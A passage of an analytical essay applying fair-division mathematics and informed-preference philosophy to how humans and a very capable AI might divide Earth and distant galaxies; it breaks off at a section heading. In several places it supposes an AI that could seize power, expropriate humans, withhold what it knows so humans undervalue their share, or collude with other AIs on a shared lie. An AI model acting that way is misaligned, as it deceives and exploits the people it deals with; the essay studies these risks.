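# Actual versus idealized human preferences as the basis for claims against AI

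## What is being divided, and how fair division measures a claim

Fair division is a field of mathematics and economics that studies how to split things among parties who want different things from them. Its methods help heirs divide estates, roommates divide rent and universities allocate places in courses. Nearly all of it concerns division among people. Writers on AI have begun to ask how humans and a very capable AI system might divide resources by agreement, and applying the theory to that case raises a difficulty that heirs and roommates rarely face.

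Suppose such an AI proposes a settlement. Humans keep Earth, with its diseases cured and everyone on it comfortable. The AI takes everything else it can reach, including distant galaxies. Most people accept at once because everything they care about is on Earth. Nobody has lied to them or threatened them. The settlement is fair by the usual tests, which measure each share by its value to the party that receives it.

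"Everything else" covers nearly all of the reachable universe, which *If the stars were given out today*, using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, puts at about 20 billion galaxies with roughly 100 billion stars in each. How much the people in this case have lost depends on how a share's value grows with its size. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) consider giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. They suggest that ordinary people might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, since the total would be so large. (0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is two million galaxies, far more than the people in the settlement got.) If value instead rises in proportion to resources, the same share is worth only 0.01% of the whole, and Earth alone is worth almost nothing by comparison. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned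 AI into sparing your life*, an essay on bargaining with a hostile AI, also expresses some sympathy for this proportional view.

### What an agreement would cover

An agreement would probably start with nearby resources, including land, energy, computing power and technologies that one side has and the other lacks. Much of this already has owners and prices. Matter and energy beyond the solar system have no owners or prices, and no one can use them yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies but also promotes their "exploration and use". According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the space frontier*, lawyers still disagree about whether that permits mining. *How to make the future better* observes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use are in these distant regions. Whoever allocates them could shape the future for a very long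 time.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* treats a galaxy as a source of usable energy, which keeps minds running, rather than as a very large estate. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one. On this account, a bigger share provides more years of life, which people may not tire of as they would tire of extra rooms.

Proposals for dividing space among people already exist, including those attached to the scenario *AI 2040*. *If the stars were given out today* considers the crudest rule, which divides the stars by present wealth. Each dollar would entitle its owner to about 4.4 million stars, and the poorest 40% of people, those with less than $10,000, would share half a percent of the total. *Agenda*, a plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes a bargain with an AI that rates its chance of seizing power at 99.9%. The AI offers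 not to try in return for 99.9% of the reachable universe.

A hasty and ill-informed division would have a precedent. *Carving up the future* recounts that Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent.

### Claims, and whether a stronger AI would honour them

A claim is what a party is owed in a division, which may differ from what it asks for or is strong enough to take. If two sisters inherit a house equally, each has a claim to half its value, even if one demands all of it and the other holds the only key. The 99.9% in *Agenda* comes from the AI's odds of winning a fight, so it measures strength, not what either side is owed.

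Arguing about claims is useful only if a stronger AI would honour them, and many people doubt that it would. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* raises the possibility that AI changes so much that property relations stop meaning anything. The doubters argue that property has always rested on force. A title deed is an entry in a government's records, and an AI that can overpower the government can ignore it. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi replies that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take about a trillion dollars of Alaskan property. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. Many AIs with property of their own would have the same worry. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer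 Daniel Filan objected that AIs could expropriate only those who produce nothing, which would mean humans and not working AIs. Assadi answered that later AIs will make today's AIs unproductive too, so a rule that allows taking property from the unproductive threatens any AI that expects to be overtaken. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single system pulls so far ahead that no one else's reaction matters to it, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property. Assadi gave a 5–10% chance to the feedback loop that might produce such a dominant system, and a reader who thinks it much more likely should find the reply much weaker.

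Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reaches a guarded optimism without appealing to rights. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc for paperclips and can either buy it from the humans who own it or steal it. The AI buys if humans would rather punish a theft than tolerate it and the punishment would hurt the AI more than paying. An AI too strong to punish still holds back if humans can flee to a rival. An AI with no rivals takes only part of what humans make if it is patient, because ruined people will make less for it to take later. Even an AI with no lasting stake in humanity may pay in advance, since it cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet. The worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

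After the first case, though, every step relies on humans making something the AI wants. Assadi's argument does not rely on this, but it requires there to be many AIs. Also, an AI could leave people enough to keep them productive, as a prudent tax collector would, without accepting that it owes them anything.

Some people want to give AIs a legal way to bargain. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose view appears in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, would let them own property and make contracts, because an AI that is itself property has no peaceful way to get what it wants. A theft several galaxies away would be over long before anyone could punish it, so Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers putting an AI guard aboard each colonising probe. Neither proposal specifies how large the human share ought to be.

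### How the tests work

A valuation is a function that assigns each possible share its worth to one party, according to that party's own preferences. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) requires only that an empty share be worth zero and that adding something to a share never make it worth less. Most of the work it surveys also assumes that valuations are additive, so someone who values a bicycle at 30 and a piano at 70 values the pair at 100.

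For the settlement above, let humans and the AI each spread 100 points over Earth and the rest of the reachable universe. The humans put 99 on Earth and 1 on the rest. The AI does the reverse. (These points are invented, but they fit the story.)

A division is envy-free if no party values another's share above its own. In symbols, v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every pair of parties i and j, where v_i is party i's valuation and A_i is its share. Humans value their share, Earth, at 99 and the AI's share at 1, while the AI values its own share at 99 and Earth at 1, so neither envies the other.

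A division is proportional if each of n parties gets at least 1/n of the total value by its own valuation, or v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(M)/n, where M is everything being divided. With two parties, each needs at least 50 of its 100 points, and both get 99.

For two parties with additive valuations, these tests are equivalent, because a share is worth at least as much as the other exactly when it is worth at least half the total. With three parties, a division can be proportional without being envy-free. In an example from Amanatidis and colleagues, one party values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8 and receives the first. She has her proportional share, since 10 is a third of 30, but she envies the party who holds the two goods worth 6, which total 12. With additive valuations, an envy-free division is always proportional. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) extends this result to subadditive valuations,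 where a combined share is never worth more than the sum of its parts valued separately.

So it matters who counts as a party. Humanity might count as one party or as eight billion, and the number of AIs might change. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that digital minds could multiply so fast that an equal stipend for everyone would fall below what a human needs to live.

Neither test compares one party's points with another's. If all the AI's points were multiplied by a million, every inequality would still hold, so an AI cannot enlarge its claim by wanting things more intensely. A simple utilitarian rule, by contrast, adds up welfare across parties, and could give everything to whichever minds turn resources into welfare most efficiently.

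The equal-income market produces a division instead of checking one. Every party gets the same budget in tokens with no other use, each good gets a price, and each party buys the best bundle it can afford. When the prices make demand for each good match its supply, the purchases are the division. (The philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of equality around an auction of this kind.) In the settlement, if each side has 100 tokens and Earth and the rest are priced at 100 each, humans buy Earth and the AI buys the rest, with nothing left over.

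With equal budgets, the outcome is envy-free because each party could have afforded any other party's bundle but chose its own. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (2026) proves that the outcome is also proportional when valuations are concave, meaning that further amounts of a good never add more than earlier ones did. For goods that can be split, *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) describes a standard way to compute the outcome, which is to find the division that maximizes the product of everyone's valuations. If goods cannot be split, a competitive equilibrium may not exist. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (Segal-Halevi, 2017) gives the smallest example, in which two parties with equal budgets want one item. Both want it at any price they can afford, and neither can buy it at a higher price. Humans and the AI would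 be in that position if Earth were the only thing on offer and nobody could divide it.

Giving the parties equal budgets assumes that they have equal claims. Segal-Halevi interprets unequal budgets as unequal entitlements, and shows that with divisible goods and linear valuations, a party with twice another's budget gets a share it considers at least twice as good as the other's. Someone who thinks humans are owed more than half, or much less, can therefore keep the market and change the budgets, but would still have to specify each party's valuations.

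### Where the valuations come from

Suppose the AI's points stay the same, but humans would put 10 on Earth and 90 on the rest if they understood what galaxies could be used for. The settlement that passed both tests now fails both, because humans would value their own share at 10 and the AI's at 90.

The market also gives a different division, although the AI, its preferences and the galaxies haven't changed. If buyers can split the rest of the universe, Earth now sells for 20 tokens and the rest for 180. At those prices, a token buys humans half a point of value wherever they spend it. They buy Earth and spend their other 80 tokens on four-ninths of the rest, close to nine billion galaxies. The AI spends all its tokens on the remaining five-ninths.

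Both tests and the market take the valuations as given and do not determine which set of points to use. In ordinary cases this does little harm, because people know roughly what a piano is worth to them. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, note that most of the literature assumes the parties can report their valuations exactly. They instead use only estimates of what each item is worth to each party, and try to keep envy small as measured by the true values. *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) deals with heirs who each know something about the estate that affects what it is worth to the other. This is closer to a negotiation in which the AI knows what a galaxy can be used for and the humans do not.

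Both approaches suppose that each party has a true valuation for the estimates to miss. For distant resources it is not obvious that people have one, and there are three candidates for the job. Actual preferences are what people prefer now, with the beliefs and aims they now have. Informed preferences are what they would prefer if they kept their present aims and knew the relevant facts. Extrapolated preferences are what they would prefer after long reflection that may also change their aims. (Idealized preferences is the general term for informed and extrapolated preferences together.)

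The 99 points on Earth express actual preferences. The 90 points on everything else could express informed preferences, if the people only had to learn what galaxies are good for, or extrapolated preferences, if they also had to start caring about different things.

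## How ignorance of a resource's value can make a division unfair

A less extreme version of the settlement shows how much a party can lose by misjudging a resource's value, and who gains from the mistake. Let E be Earth's resources and G the resources beyond the solar system. Humans now put 95 of their 100 points on E and 5 on G. The AI has some use for Earth and puts 20 on E and 80 on G.

Giving E to humans and G to the AI is envy-free. Humans hold 95 points and value the AI's share at 5, while the AI holds 80 and values Earth at 20. Now suppose that humans would put 30 on E and 70 on G if they kept their present aims and learned what galaxies are good for. They would then hold 30 points and envy a share worth 70. (This needn't mean that they like Earth any less. The points always sum to 100, so Earth's number falls when the rest turns out to be worth more.)

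For half the total by their informed valuation, they need some fraction x of G on top of Earth:

30 + 70x = 50, so x = 2/7.

The AI keeps the other 5/7 of G, which it values at 57.1 points. If humans didn't know G's value, the AI would keep all of it, for 80 points, so their ignorance is worth almost 23 points to the AI.

The AI must give up at least 2/7 of G for the division to pass the tests. It could give up as much as 3/8, which would leave it with 50 and humans with 56.25. Neither side would envy the other at any fraction in this range, so they could still bargain over the exact amount.

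Some mistakes about a resource's value don't make a division unfair. If humans keep Earth and assign g points to the galaxies (G), their claim to G is (g − 50)/g, or zero if g is 50 or less. They could learn that the galaxies are worth 45 points to them instead of 5, and the original settlement would still be fair. It becomes unfair only if the better-informed value is above 50.

The equal-income market gives humans the same two-sevenths of the galaxies. Suppose each party has one token, and Earth is priced at 0.6 and the galaxies at 1.4. A token buys informed humans 50 points on either good, since 30/0.6 and 70/1.4 are both 50. It buys the AI about 33 points on Earth or 57 on galaxies, so the AI spends its whole token on galaxies and gets 1/1.4, or 5/7, of them. Humans buy Earth and spend their remaining 0.4 on the other 2/7. Humans buy some of both goods only when prices match their own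 valuation, and at those prices half the tokens buy half the points, so they end with exactly 50 and all the gain from trade goes to the AI.

If humans instead bid according to their actual valuation, they spend their whole token on Earth, because prices can't correct the buyers' own mistake about what a resource is worth.

Hiding goods can remove envy. *Fair Division through Information Withholding* (2019) calls a division envy-free up to k hidden goods if hiding some k goods from everyone but their owners would remove all envy. In the earlier example, the party with a good worth 10 envied someone with two goods worth 6 each, but would stop if the other owner hid one of the two. Humans who don't know what a galaxy can do are in much the same position, because their ignorance can prevent envy without anyone hiding the galaxy.

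### Splitting everything in half

If each party takes half of E and half of G, their shares are identical, so neither can prefer the other's, whatever humans would think of galaxies. De Clippel (2004) makes the same point in *Equity, Envy and Efficiency under Asymmetric Information* for any number of parties who know different things, since an equal split of everything in every possible state of the world is always envy-free.

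The safety has a price, and who pays it depends on whether humans are mistaken.

| Division | Humans, actual valuation | Humans, informed valuation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to humans, G to the AI | 95 | 30 | 80 |
| E and 2/7 of G to humans, the rest to the AI | 96.4 | 50 | 57.1 |
| Half of each good to each party | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the informed valuation is correct, humans lose nothing from halving compared with the market, and the AI loses about 7 points. If humans already value things correctly, they lose 45 points and the AI loses 30. Halving also gives the AI half of Earth, which most people would presumably refuse. "Half" has a clear meaning only for things that are alike. Hydrogen is easy to divide into equal quantities, but somebody would have to decide how to divide Earth.

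De Clippel shows that the loss can be unavoidable. In one example, three people divide a sum of money that may be 1,800 or 1,200. Two of them don't know which it is, and one of those two dislikes risk. The third knows the sum and can see in each case whether anyone is getting more, so the only envy-free rule gives everyone 600 when the sum is large and 400 when it is small. All three would prefer a division in which the cautious person took a flat 498 and the other uninformed person took on the risk in return for a slightly higher average. But when the sum was large, the risk-taker would get 701 and the informed person 601, so the informed person would envy the risk-taker. When people know different things, a division may have to give up either efficiency or freedom from envy.

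Halving also protects humans only while they keep their half of G. If trade is allowed immediately, they will swap it for the AI's half of Earth. Both sides gain by their present valuations, with humans going from 50 points to 95 and the AI from 50 to 80. But the swap recreates the earlier settlement, which is worth only 30 points to humans by their informed valuations.

Gajdos and Tallon (2002), in *Fairness under Uncertainty*, offer a defence of this kind of trade. They consider giving everyone equal rights to uncertain future resources and letting people exchange them. Anyone could have kept an equal share of whatever turned up, so any envy that appears later comes from voluntary trade, and nobody can complain of having started at a disadvantage. This seems right when people disagree about the odds or differ in how much risk they will bear. It is much less convincing if one side doesn't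 know what it is selling. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, which is about division among people, recalls that ordinary Russians received shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. (Some of the sellers probably just needed the money, and would have sold anyway.)

### Four kinds of ignorance

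The move from 5 points to 70 could have several causes, and the mathematics of fair division works far better for some of them than for others.

People may agree on what a ton of usable matter is worth but not know how many tons they can reach. This kind of ignorance is the easiest to handle, because they can use probabilities in place of the missing number. In *Fair division of indivisible goods under risk*, Lumet, Bouveret and Lemaître study goods that each turn out good or bad after the division. The divider knows the chance of each outcome beforehand. Anyone who knows those chances can calculate what a share is worth on average.

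People may not know what a resource can be used for. Two people can agree on the number of galaxies but value them very differently because they disagree about whether a galaxy's energy could keep minds running. That question has a definite answer, so people can at least list the possibilities and give each rough odds. An AI might already know which one is correct.

A resource may have uses that no one has thought of yet. Gajdos and Tallon describe uncertainty with a fixed list of possible states of the world, and each person gives every state a probability and a value. A use missing from the list has neither, so it adds nothing to what a share seems to be worth. Someone selling land above a uranium deposit in 1800 could not have allowed for nuclear power, however carefully they estimated the odds of everything they had thought of. Adding an entry for "something else" doesn't help much, because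 nobody could say what the land would be worth in that case.

Finally, people may know a fact without grasping it. Someone may know that 20 billion galaxies are within reach and still care about a thousand of them roughly as much as about one. Such preferences are called scope-insensitive, and it is disputed whether they involve a mistake. More information is unlikely to change them, since the person already knows the number. So someone who gives G 5 points might revise that score after an hour's reading, or might have already done the reading and still give it 5.

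Nearly all the formal work deals with unknown quantities, or with unknown uses whose odds somebody can state.

### Fair in expectation and fair afterwards

When a good's value is uncertain, the parties can judge a division before they learn the facts or after. A division is ex ante envy-free if no party expects to prefer another's share, and ex post envy-free if no party actually prefers another's share once the facts are in. Gajdos and Tallon write the ex ante condition as

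Σ π_i(s) u_i(A_i(s)) ≥ Σ π_i(s) u_i(A_j(s)),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, π_i(s) is the probability party i gives to state s, u_i is its valuation, and A_i(s) is what it receives in that state. The ex post condition drops the probabilities and requires u_i(A_i(s)) ≥ u_i(A_j(s)) in every state. A division that meets the ex post condition also meets the ex ante one, because multiplying each inequality by its probability and adding them up gives the first formula. The reverse doesn't hold, since a good result in one state can make up for a bad one in another.

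They illustrate the appeal of the stricter test with unemployment. Some people are more likely than others to lose their jobs, through no action of their own. After a downturn, it is hard to see why someone who lost a job should have to envy someone who kept one just because their odds were different beforehand. But the stricter test also rules out bets that both sides want. If two people share a fixed sum and disagree about which of two events will happen, each would like more of the money in the event they think more likely. The only ex post envy-free division gives each of them half in either event, and both would rather make a bet that departs from it.

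An example in *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) shows how far the two tests can diverge. Tina, who fishes only for tuna, and Sam, who fishes only for salmon, are dividing three fishing grounds. Two are well known and yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored. For each species separately, it has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons and otherwise holds none.

Suppose Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one. Each expects 10 tons, so the division is ex ante envy-free. Afterwards, Sam almost certainly has nothing and envies Tina. Both are content only if the unexplored ground turns out to hold salmon and no tuna, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

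In another division, each of them gets one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one. Tina expects 5 tons from her own share and 15 from Sam's, so she envies him at the outset. But there is a 99% chance that the unexplored ground holds no tuna, in which case she has nothing to envy. Sam never envies her, so this division is ex post envy-free with probability 0.99.

The second division is about a hundred times better on the ex post measure, but it resembles the settlement with the AI in that both sides keep something familiar and one also takes the unexplored part without giving anything in return. Tina has given up a prospect worth 10 tons to her on average, twice what she kept. The ex post probability doesn't reflect this loss because it depends only on how often envy occurs, not on how large it is, so missing 1,000 tons counts the same as missing one. If galaxies would probably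 mean little to humans but have a small chance of meaning an enormous amount, a division that gives them all to the AI will also look good on this measure.

Under some conditions, a division that is envy-free ex ante also has the best possible chance of being envy-free ex post. Igarashi and Oh prove this for two parties when each item's value follows the same distribution for both, and when every item behaves like a bundle of some number of identical, independent smaller items. Fishing grounds can fit this description. If catches arrive at random at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution), a ground with six times the rate of another is like six independent copies of the other combined.

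If ties never happen, dividing the small items equally gives the best chance that both parties are content. Let p be the chance that a party finds the first share more valuable. The party who receives the first share is then content with probability p, and the party who receives the second is content with probability 1 − p. Their values are independent, so both are content with probability p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, as it is when the small items are divided equally.

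That maximum is only 1/4, so even the best available division leaves someone envious three times out of four. For n parties, the maximum is 1/nⁿ, which is 1/27 for three.

With three or more parties the result needs a further condition. Either the small items' values never take any particular number with positive probability, or their distribution is log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak and tails that thin out quickly. Without this, equal shares can lose. In a counterexample with 3,000 items drawn from one distribution, giving three people 1,000 items each is less likely to end without envy than giving them 998, 1,001 and 1,001. (ChatGPT found it.)

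Humans and an AI would not meet these conditions. They want different things, so there is no reason to expect a galaxy's value to follow the same distribution for both. Igarashi and Oh show that when the distributions differ between two parties but are all log-concave, a division that is envy-free ex ante still has at least a 13.5% chance of being envy-free afterwards. But this guarantee doesn't cover a good that is probably useless and possibly wonderful, like the unexplored ground, because the distribution of its value isn't log-concave.

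The theorem also requires the values of different items to be independent. If the value of a thousand galaxies depended on whether one technology worked, they would all be valuable or all be nearly worthless, so having many of them would not average out the risk.

If both sides wanted a galaxy for its energy, they might end up valuing it equally. Igarashi and Oh illustrate this case with 100 one-dollar bills and a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of paying $10,000. Giving one person the bills and the other the ticket is fair in expectation, since both are worth $100, but one person always envies the other afterwards, whether the ticket wins or loses. Splitting the bills equally and also giving one person the ticket ends without envy 99% of the time, but the person without the ticket gets only $50, while the other gets $150 in expectation.

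### Errors in the valuations

Whoever divides the goods may also have only estimates of how much each party truly values them. Dang and colleagues study this problem for indivisible items and additive valuations.

In their main case the errors can follow any pattern, but none is larger than some number ε. The division uses a procedure called Round-Robin, in which parties take turns and each receives the remaining item with the highest estimated value to it. With m items, n parties and no item worth more than b to anyone, they prove that one party's envy of another is at most

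2ε⌈m/n⌉ + b,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The last term would be there even if the estimates were perfect, because someone has to pick first. Dang and colleagues also prove that no deterministic procedure can guarantee less than 2εm/n, so Round-Robin is close to the best possible.

The bound is useful for Earth and the galaxies only when errors are small. Suppose two parties divide 200 lots, 100 equal lots of Earth and 100 of the galaxies. Informed humans value an Earth lot at 0.3 points and a galaxy lot at 0.7. The AI values a galaxy lot at 0.8, the highest value anyone places on a lot. If the estimates are off by at most 0.01 per lot, envy can't exceed 2.8 points out of 100. But if the estimates are humans' actual valuations, 0.95 for an Earth lot and 0.05 for a galaxy lot, each is off by 0.65. The bound is then 130.8 points, which guarantees nothing because all the lots together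 are worth only 100. Round-Robin would give humans all the Earth lots and the AI all the galaxy lots, and informed humans would value the AI's share 40 points above their own.

The harm depends on whether a party underrates some kinds of item relative to others, as well as on the size of its errors. Dang and colleagues show that a party could underrate every item by the same amount, even a large one, without weakening the bound, because Round-Robin gives everyone about the same number of items. To prove that no procedure can do much better, they consider a party that has slightly overrated everything it received and slightly underrated everything that went to someone else. Humans would be in that position on a much larger scale, and they would have received Earth because they overrated it rather than through bad luck.

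Large errors do less damage if they are random. Dang and colleagues also consider true values drawn independently from one distribution and errors drawn independently from another, with the same two distributions for every party and item. Giving each item to whoever seems to value it most is then very likely to be envy-free when there are many items. Someone may seem to value an item most only because of an error, but on average they do value it more than the others do, and totals over many items are likely to reflect that average.

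This reasoning works only if there are many separate errors. If humans undervalue galaxies because they lack one fact about what galaxies can do, they make the same error about every galaxy, and adding a billion more galaxies would not cancel it. The guarantees cover errors that are small or that scatter in the same way for everyone, but this error is large, concentrated on one kind of good, and made only by the humans.

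It might help if the truth came out along the way. Dang and colleagues study a version in which items arrive one at a time, and the true value of each appears as soon as somebody has received it. Their algorithm keeps a running record of how unbalanced the division has become by true values, then assigns the next item with a weighted coin that favours restoring the balance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest envy is at most on the order of

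√n (log(mn/δ) + mε).

For very small errors, this grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. For larger errors, the mε term dominates, and envy can still grow in proportion to the number of items even though every past value is known.

That is partly because the algorithm uses past values only to keep the balance, and takes the estimate for each new item as given. Humans who discovered that their first galaxy was worth fourteen times their estimate would surely revise their estimate for the next one, and might do better than the bound suggests. But they would need to find out soon, and a distant galaxy's value might not be apparent until very long after someone received it.

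### When one party knows what the other's share is worth

In most of these models nobody knows the true values until after the division, but an AI might know them at the start. Economists have a model for this case, developed for auctions such as sales of drilling rights. The value of a plot depends on how much oil is under it, and each bidder may have different evidence about the amount. A bidder who learned what the others knew would change its bid.

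*Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (2025) models what each party i knows about the goods as a private signal s_i. The party's valuation v_i(X, s) depends on the bundle X and on every party's signal, s = (s_1, …, s_n). Each party knows how signals determine values but sees only its own signal. In the example of Earth and the galaxies, the AI's signal would be its knowledge of what a galaxy can be used for. Humans put 5 points on G, but would put 70 if they saw that signal.

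The AI would then have a reason to withhold what it knows. It gets 57.1 points from the market if it shares that knowledge, but 80 if it persuades humans that galaxies are of little use to them.

*Fair Division with Interdependent Values* examines whether a well-designed procedure can avoid this problem. The procedure divides the goods according to the parties' reports, without any payments. A set of reports is an equilibrium if no party would gain by changing its own report, given what it knows and what the others have reported.

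For two parties with equal claims, the paper adapts the rule in which one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Each party reports its own signal and a guess at the other's. The procedure uses the cutter's report to split the goods into two bundles, then gives the chooser whichever bundle is better according to the chooser's report. There is always an equilibrium in which both parties report truthfully and guess correctly. In that equilibrium, the chooser does not envy the cutter when the bundles are judged by their true values. The cutter may envy the chooser because the goods are indivisible, but removing any one item from the chooser's bundle would end that envy.

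If humans are the choosers, this equilibrium protects them as long as they correctly guess what the AI knows, but that is the information they lack. Other equilibria may be unfair. The paper proves that no procedure that always has an equilibrium can make all its equilibria fair, even when each item is worth either 0 or 1 and one party has all the information.

The proof uses two parties and four goods, and only the first party knows what the goods are worth to each of them. Suppose all four are worth 1. A fair equilibrium must then give each party two goods, based on some report by the first party. Suppose instead that only the two goods that went to the first party are worth anything. If the first party sends the same report, it receives everything of value, so it has no reason to send a different one. The second party has only the information in the report and believes that it holds half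 the total value, so it has no reason to object. The reports are therefore still an equilibrium, even though the second party receives nothing of value.

With three or more parties, a procedure can check the reports against one another. The paper describes one in which each party reports everyone's signals, and the procedure acts on any version that all but one of them agree on. No single party can then change the result by lying. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, and the resulting division can be as fair as any known method allows. Several AIs that knew the same facts might therefore prevent one another from lying. But if all the AIs told the same lie about what galaxies were good for, the procedure would act on it. No single AI could change the outcome by telling the truth, nor could humans change it by disagreeing.

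## Preferences corrected for missing information

What a share is worth to someone depends on what they want and on what they think the share would bring them. Information can correct the beliefs without touching the wants. Write u(o) for how much a person wants outcome o, and p(o | S) for the probability they give to that outcome if they receive share S. Their actual valuation is

v(S) = Σ p(o | S) u(o),

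and their informed valuation is

v*(S) = Σ q(o | S) u(o),

where q is the probability that the relevant facts support. The aims, u, are the same in both lines.

Suppose Ana gives Earth 95 points and the galaxies 5, like the humans in the earlier example. By her aims, Earth is worth 30, and the galaxies are worth 70 if their energy could keep human minds running and nothing if it couldn't. She thinks there is a 2.3% chance that it could, so the galaxies are worth about 1.6 to her, or about 5% of the combined value of Earth and the galaxies. When she learns that the energy could keep minds running, she gives the galaxies 70 points, although her aims haven't changed. Ben also gives the galaxies 5 points, but he already believed that they could keep minds running and doesn't much care. Learning the same fact therefore doesn't change how he divides his points.

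The equations make the split between beliefs and aims look cleaner than it is. Most philosophers who worked on informed preferences let information change people's aims as well as their beliefs, and much of the trouble with the idea comes from that.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, starts from Hobbes's view that whatever someone desires is good for them. People are often disappointed when they get what they desired, so Sidgwick concludes that desire shows only what seems good. He takes a person's good to be what they would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The forecast has to be emotional too because people can know that champagne will make them ill and still drink it, without feeling beforehand how bad it will be.

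The person must also think the thing is attainable. Sensible people stop longing for fine weather or great wealth when they can do nothing to get it, but they still value it just as much. People who have never had any prospect of getting a galaxy may likewise have stopped wanting one, or never started, so a low score could reflect resignation as well as ignorance.

Sidgwick argues that later satisfaction doesn't prove that a life was good for someone. A person might sink into the life of a "contented pig" and never regret it, because that life has lowered what they want. He therefore defines a person's good on the whole as what they would want now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them.

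In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt used the forecast to test whether a desire is rational. A desire passes if it survives exposure to logic and to the relevant available facts, with each fact vividly in mind. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, after therapies that work partly by confronting patients with facts. A desire that fades during the process fails the test, even if the person had wanted the thing for its own sake. A lifelong attachment to Earth could fade this way. Because the process can change a person's aims, Brandt's test falls somewhere between informed and extrapolated preferences.

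Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treats reasons for action as a matter of what would advance a person's ends. His formula for a person's good, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances. A's good is what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want in A's actual position. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help, and would want the actual Lonnie to want those. If the actual Lonnie happens to drink some and recovers, he may come to prefer them without ever learning why, but nobody will discover the value of a galaxy by chance in this way.

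All three accounts describe what is good for one person, and none concerns division. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks what a moral theory should promote on someone's behalf, and notes that consequentialists have typically said that person's well-being. If they are right, a theory of someone's good would help to set their claim. But such theories usually leave out some desires. Sidgwick considers only what a man wants for himself. Nobody alive could do much personally with a thousand galaxies, so most of what people might want from them is for descendants, strangers, or minds that don't exist yet. A valuation in fair division counts those wishes too, so an informed valuation has to include more than informed self-interest.

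### Advice from an informed self

Railton asks for A+'s advice because an informed person and an uninformed one can need different things. The pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the showing times. A fully informed version of her already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up, so a theory that simply adopted that version's wants would imply that looking them up has no value for her. As an advisor, however, the informed version would tell her to look them up.

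Asking what informed people would advise, rather than what they would want for themselves, avoids the conditional fallacy, which here means judging what someone needs by imagining them in a situation where they no longer need it. In a negotiation over space, for example, humans who knew everything about galaxies would have no use for a survey or a century's delay before signing. But if they were advising people who know as little as present humans do, they might strongly recommend both. They might also recommend a smaller share, or one managed by trustees, if people with present abilities would otherwise mismanage it.

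### Comparing lives nobody has lived

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because the informed person would have to know what every option would be like to rank them. As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct the argument, some lives can't be judged without living them, and living one can leave a person unable to live another in the same frame of mind. A later paper by Sobel gives the example of someone who has had hundreds of kisses and can't find out what the next would have been like as a first.

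Giving the person amnesia between lives, then returning all her memories at the end, may not help. Once she remembers a thousand lives, she may no longer judge any of them as she did while living it. Her outlook also changes over time, so she has many informed selves, who may disagree. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh one against another. The co-authors suggest letting them vote and trade. Zhuang notes that Connie Rosati raised similar doubts in 1995 about whether an idealized self could compare such different experiences.

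*Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, avoids the problem by rejecting the premise that the judge must never err, and reports that a thesis by Stephen Campbell does the same. Campbell thinks a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as when people compare ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa, whose thesis the summary also covers, goes further and denies that a judge must take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Tupa doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. That doubt seems too strong for some experiences, such as a first kiss, but about right for many other things.

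Establishing a claim to a galaxy requires much less than ranking all possible lives. By the earlier formula, humans who keep Earth have a claim to some of the galaxies only if g, their points for the galaxies, is above 50. If their informed selves all gave less than 50, there would be no claim, however much those selves disagreed. If they gave between 60 and 75, the claim would range from a sixth to a third of the galaxies, and all of them would support at least a sixth.

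The difficulty also depends on what people would do with the galaxies. If they wanted more years of roughly the life they have now, or more people living it, a judge wouldn't need to have had strange experiences to assess that. If the main use were a new kind of mind with new kinds of feeling, Sobel's argument would apply in full, and the informed selves' answers might range from 0 to 100.

### Information that harms or estranges

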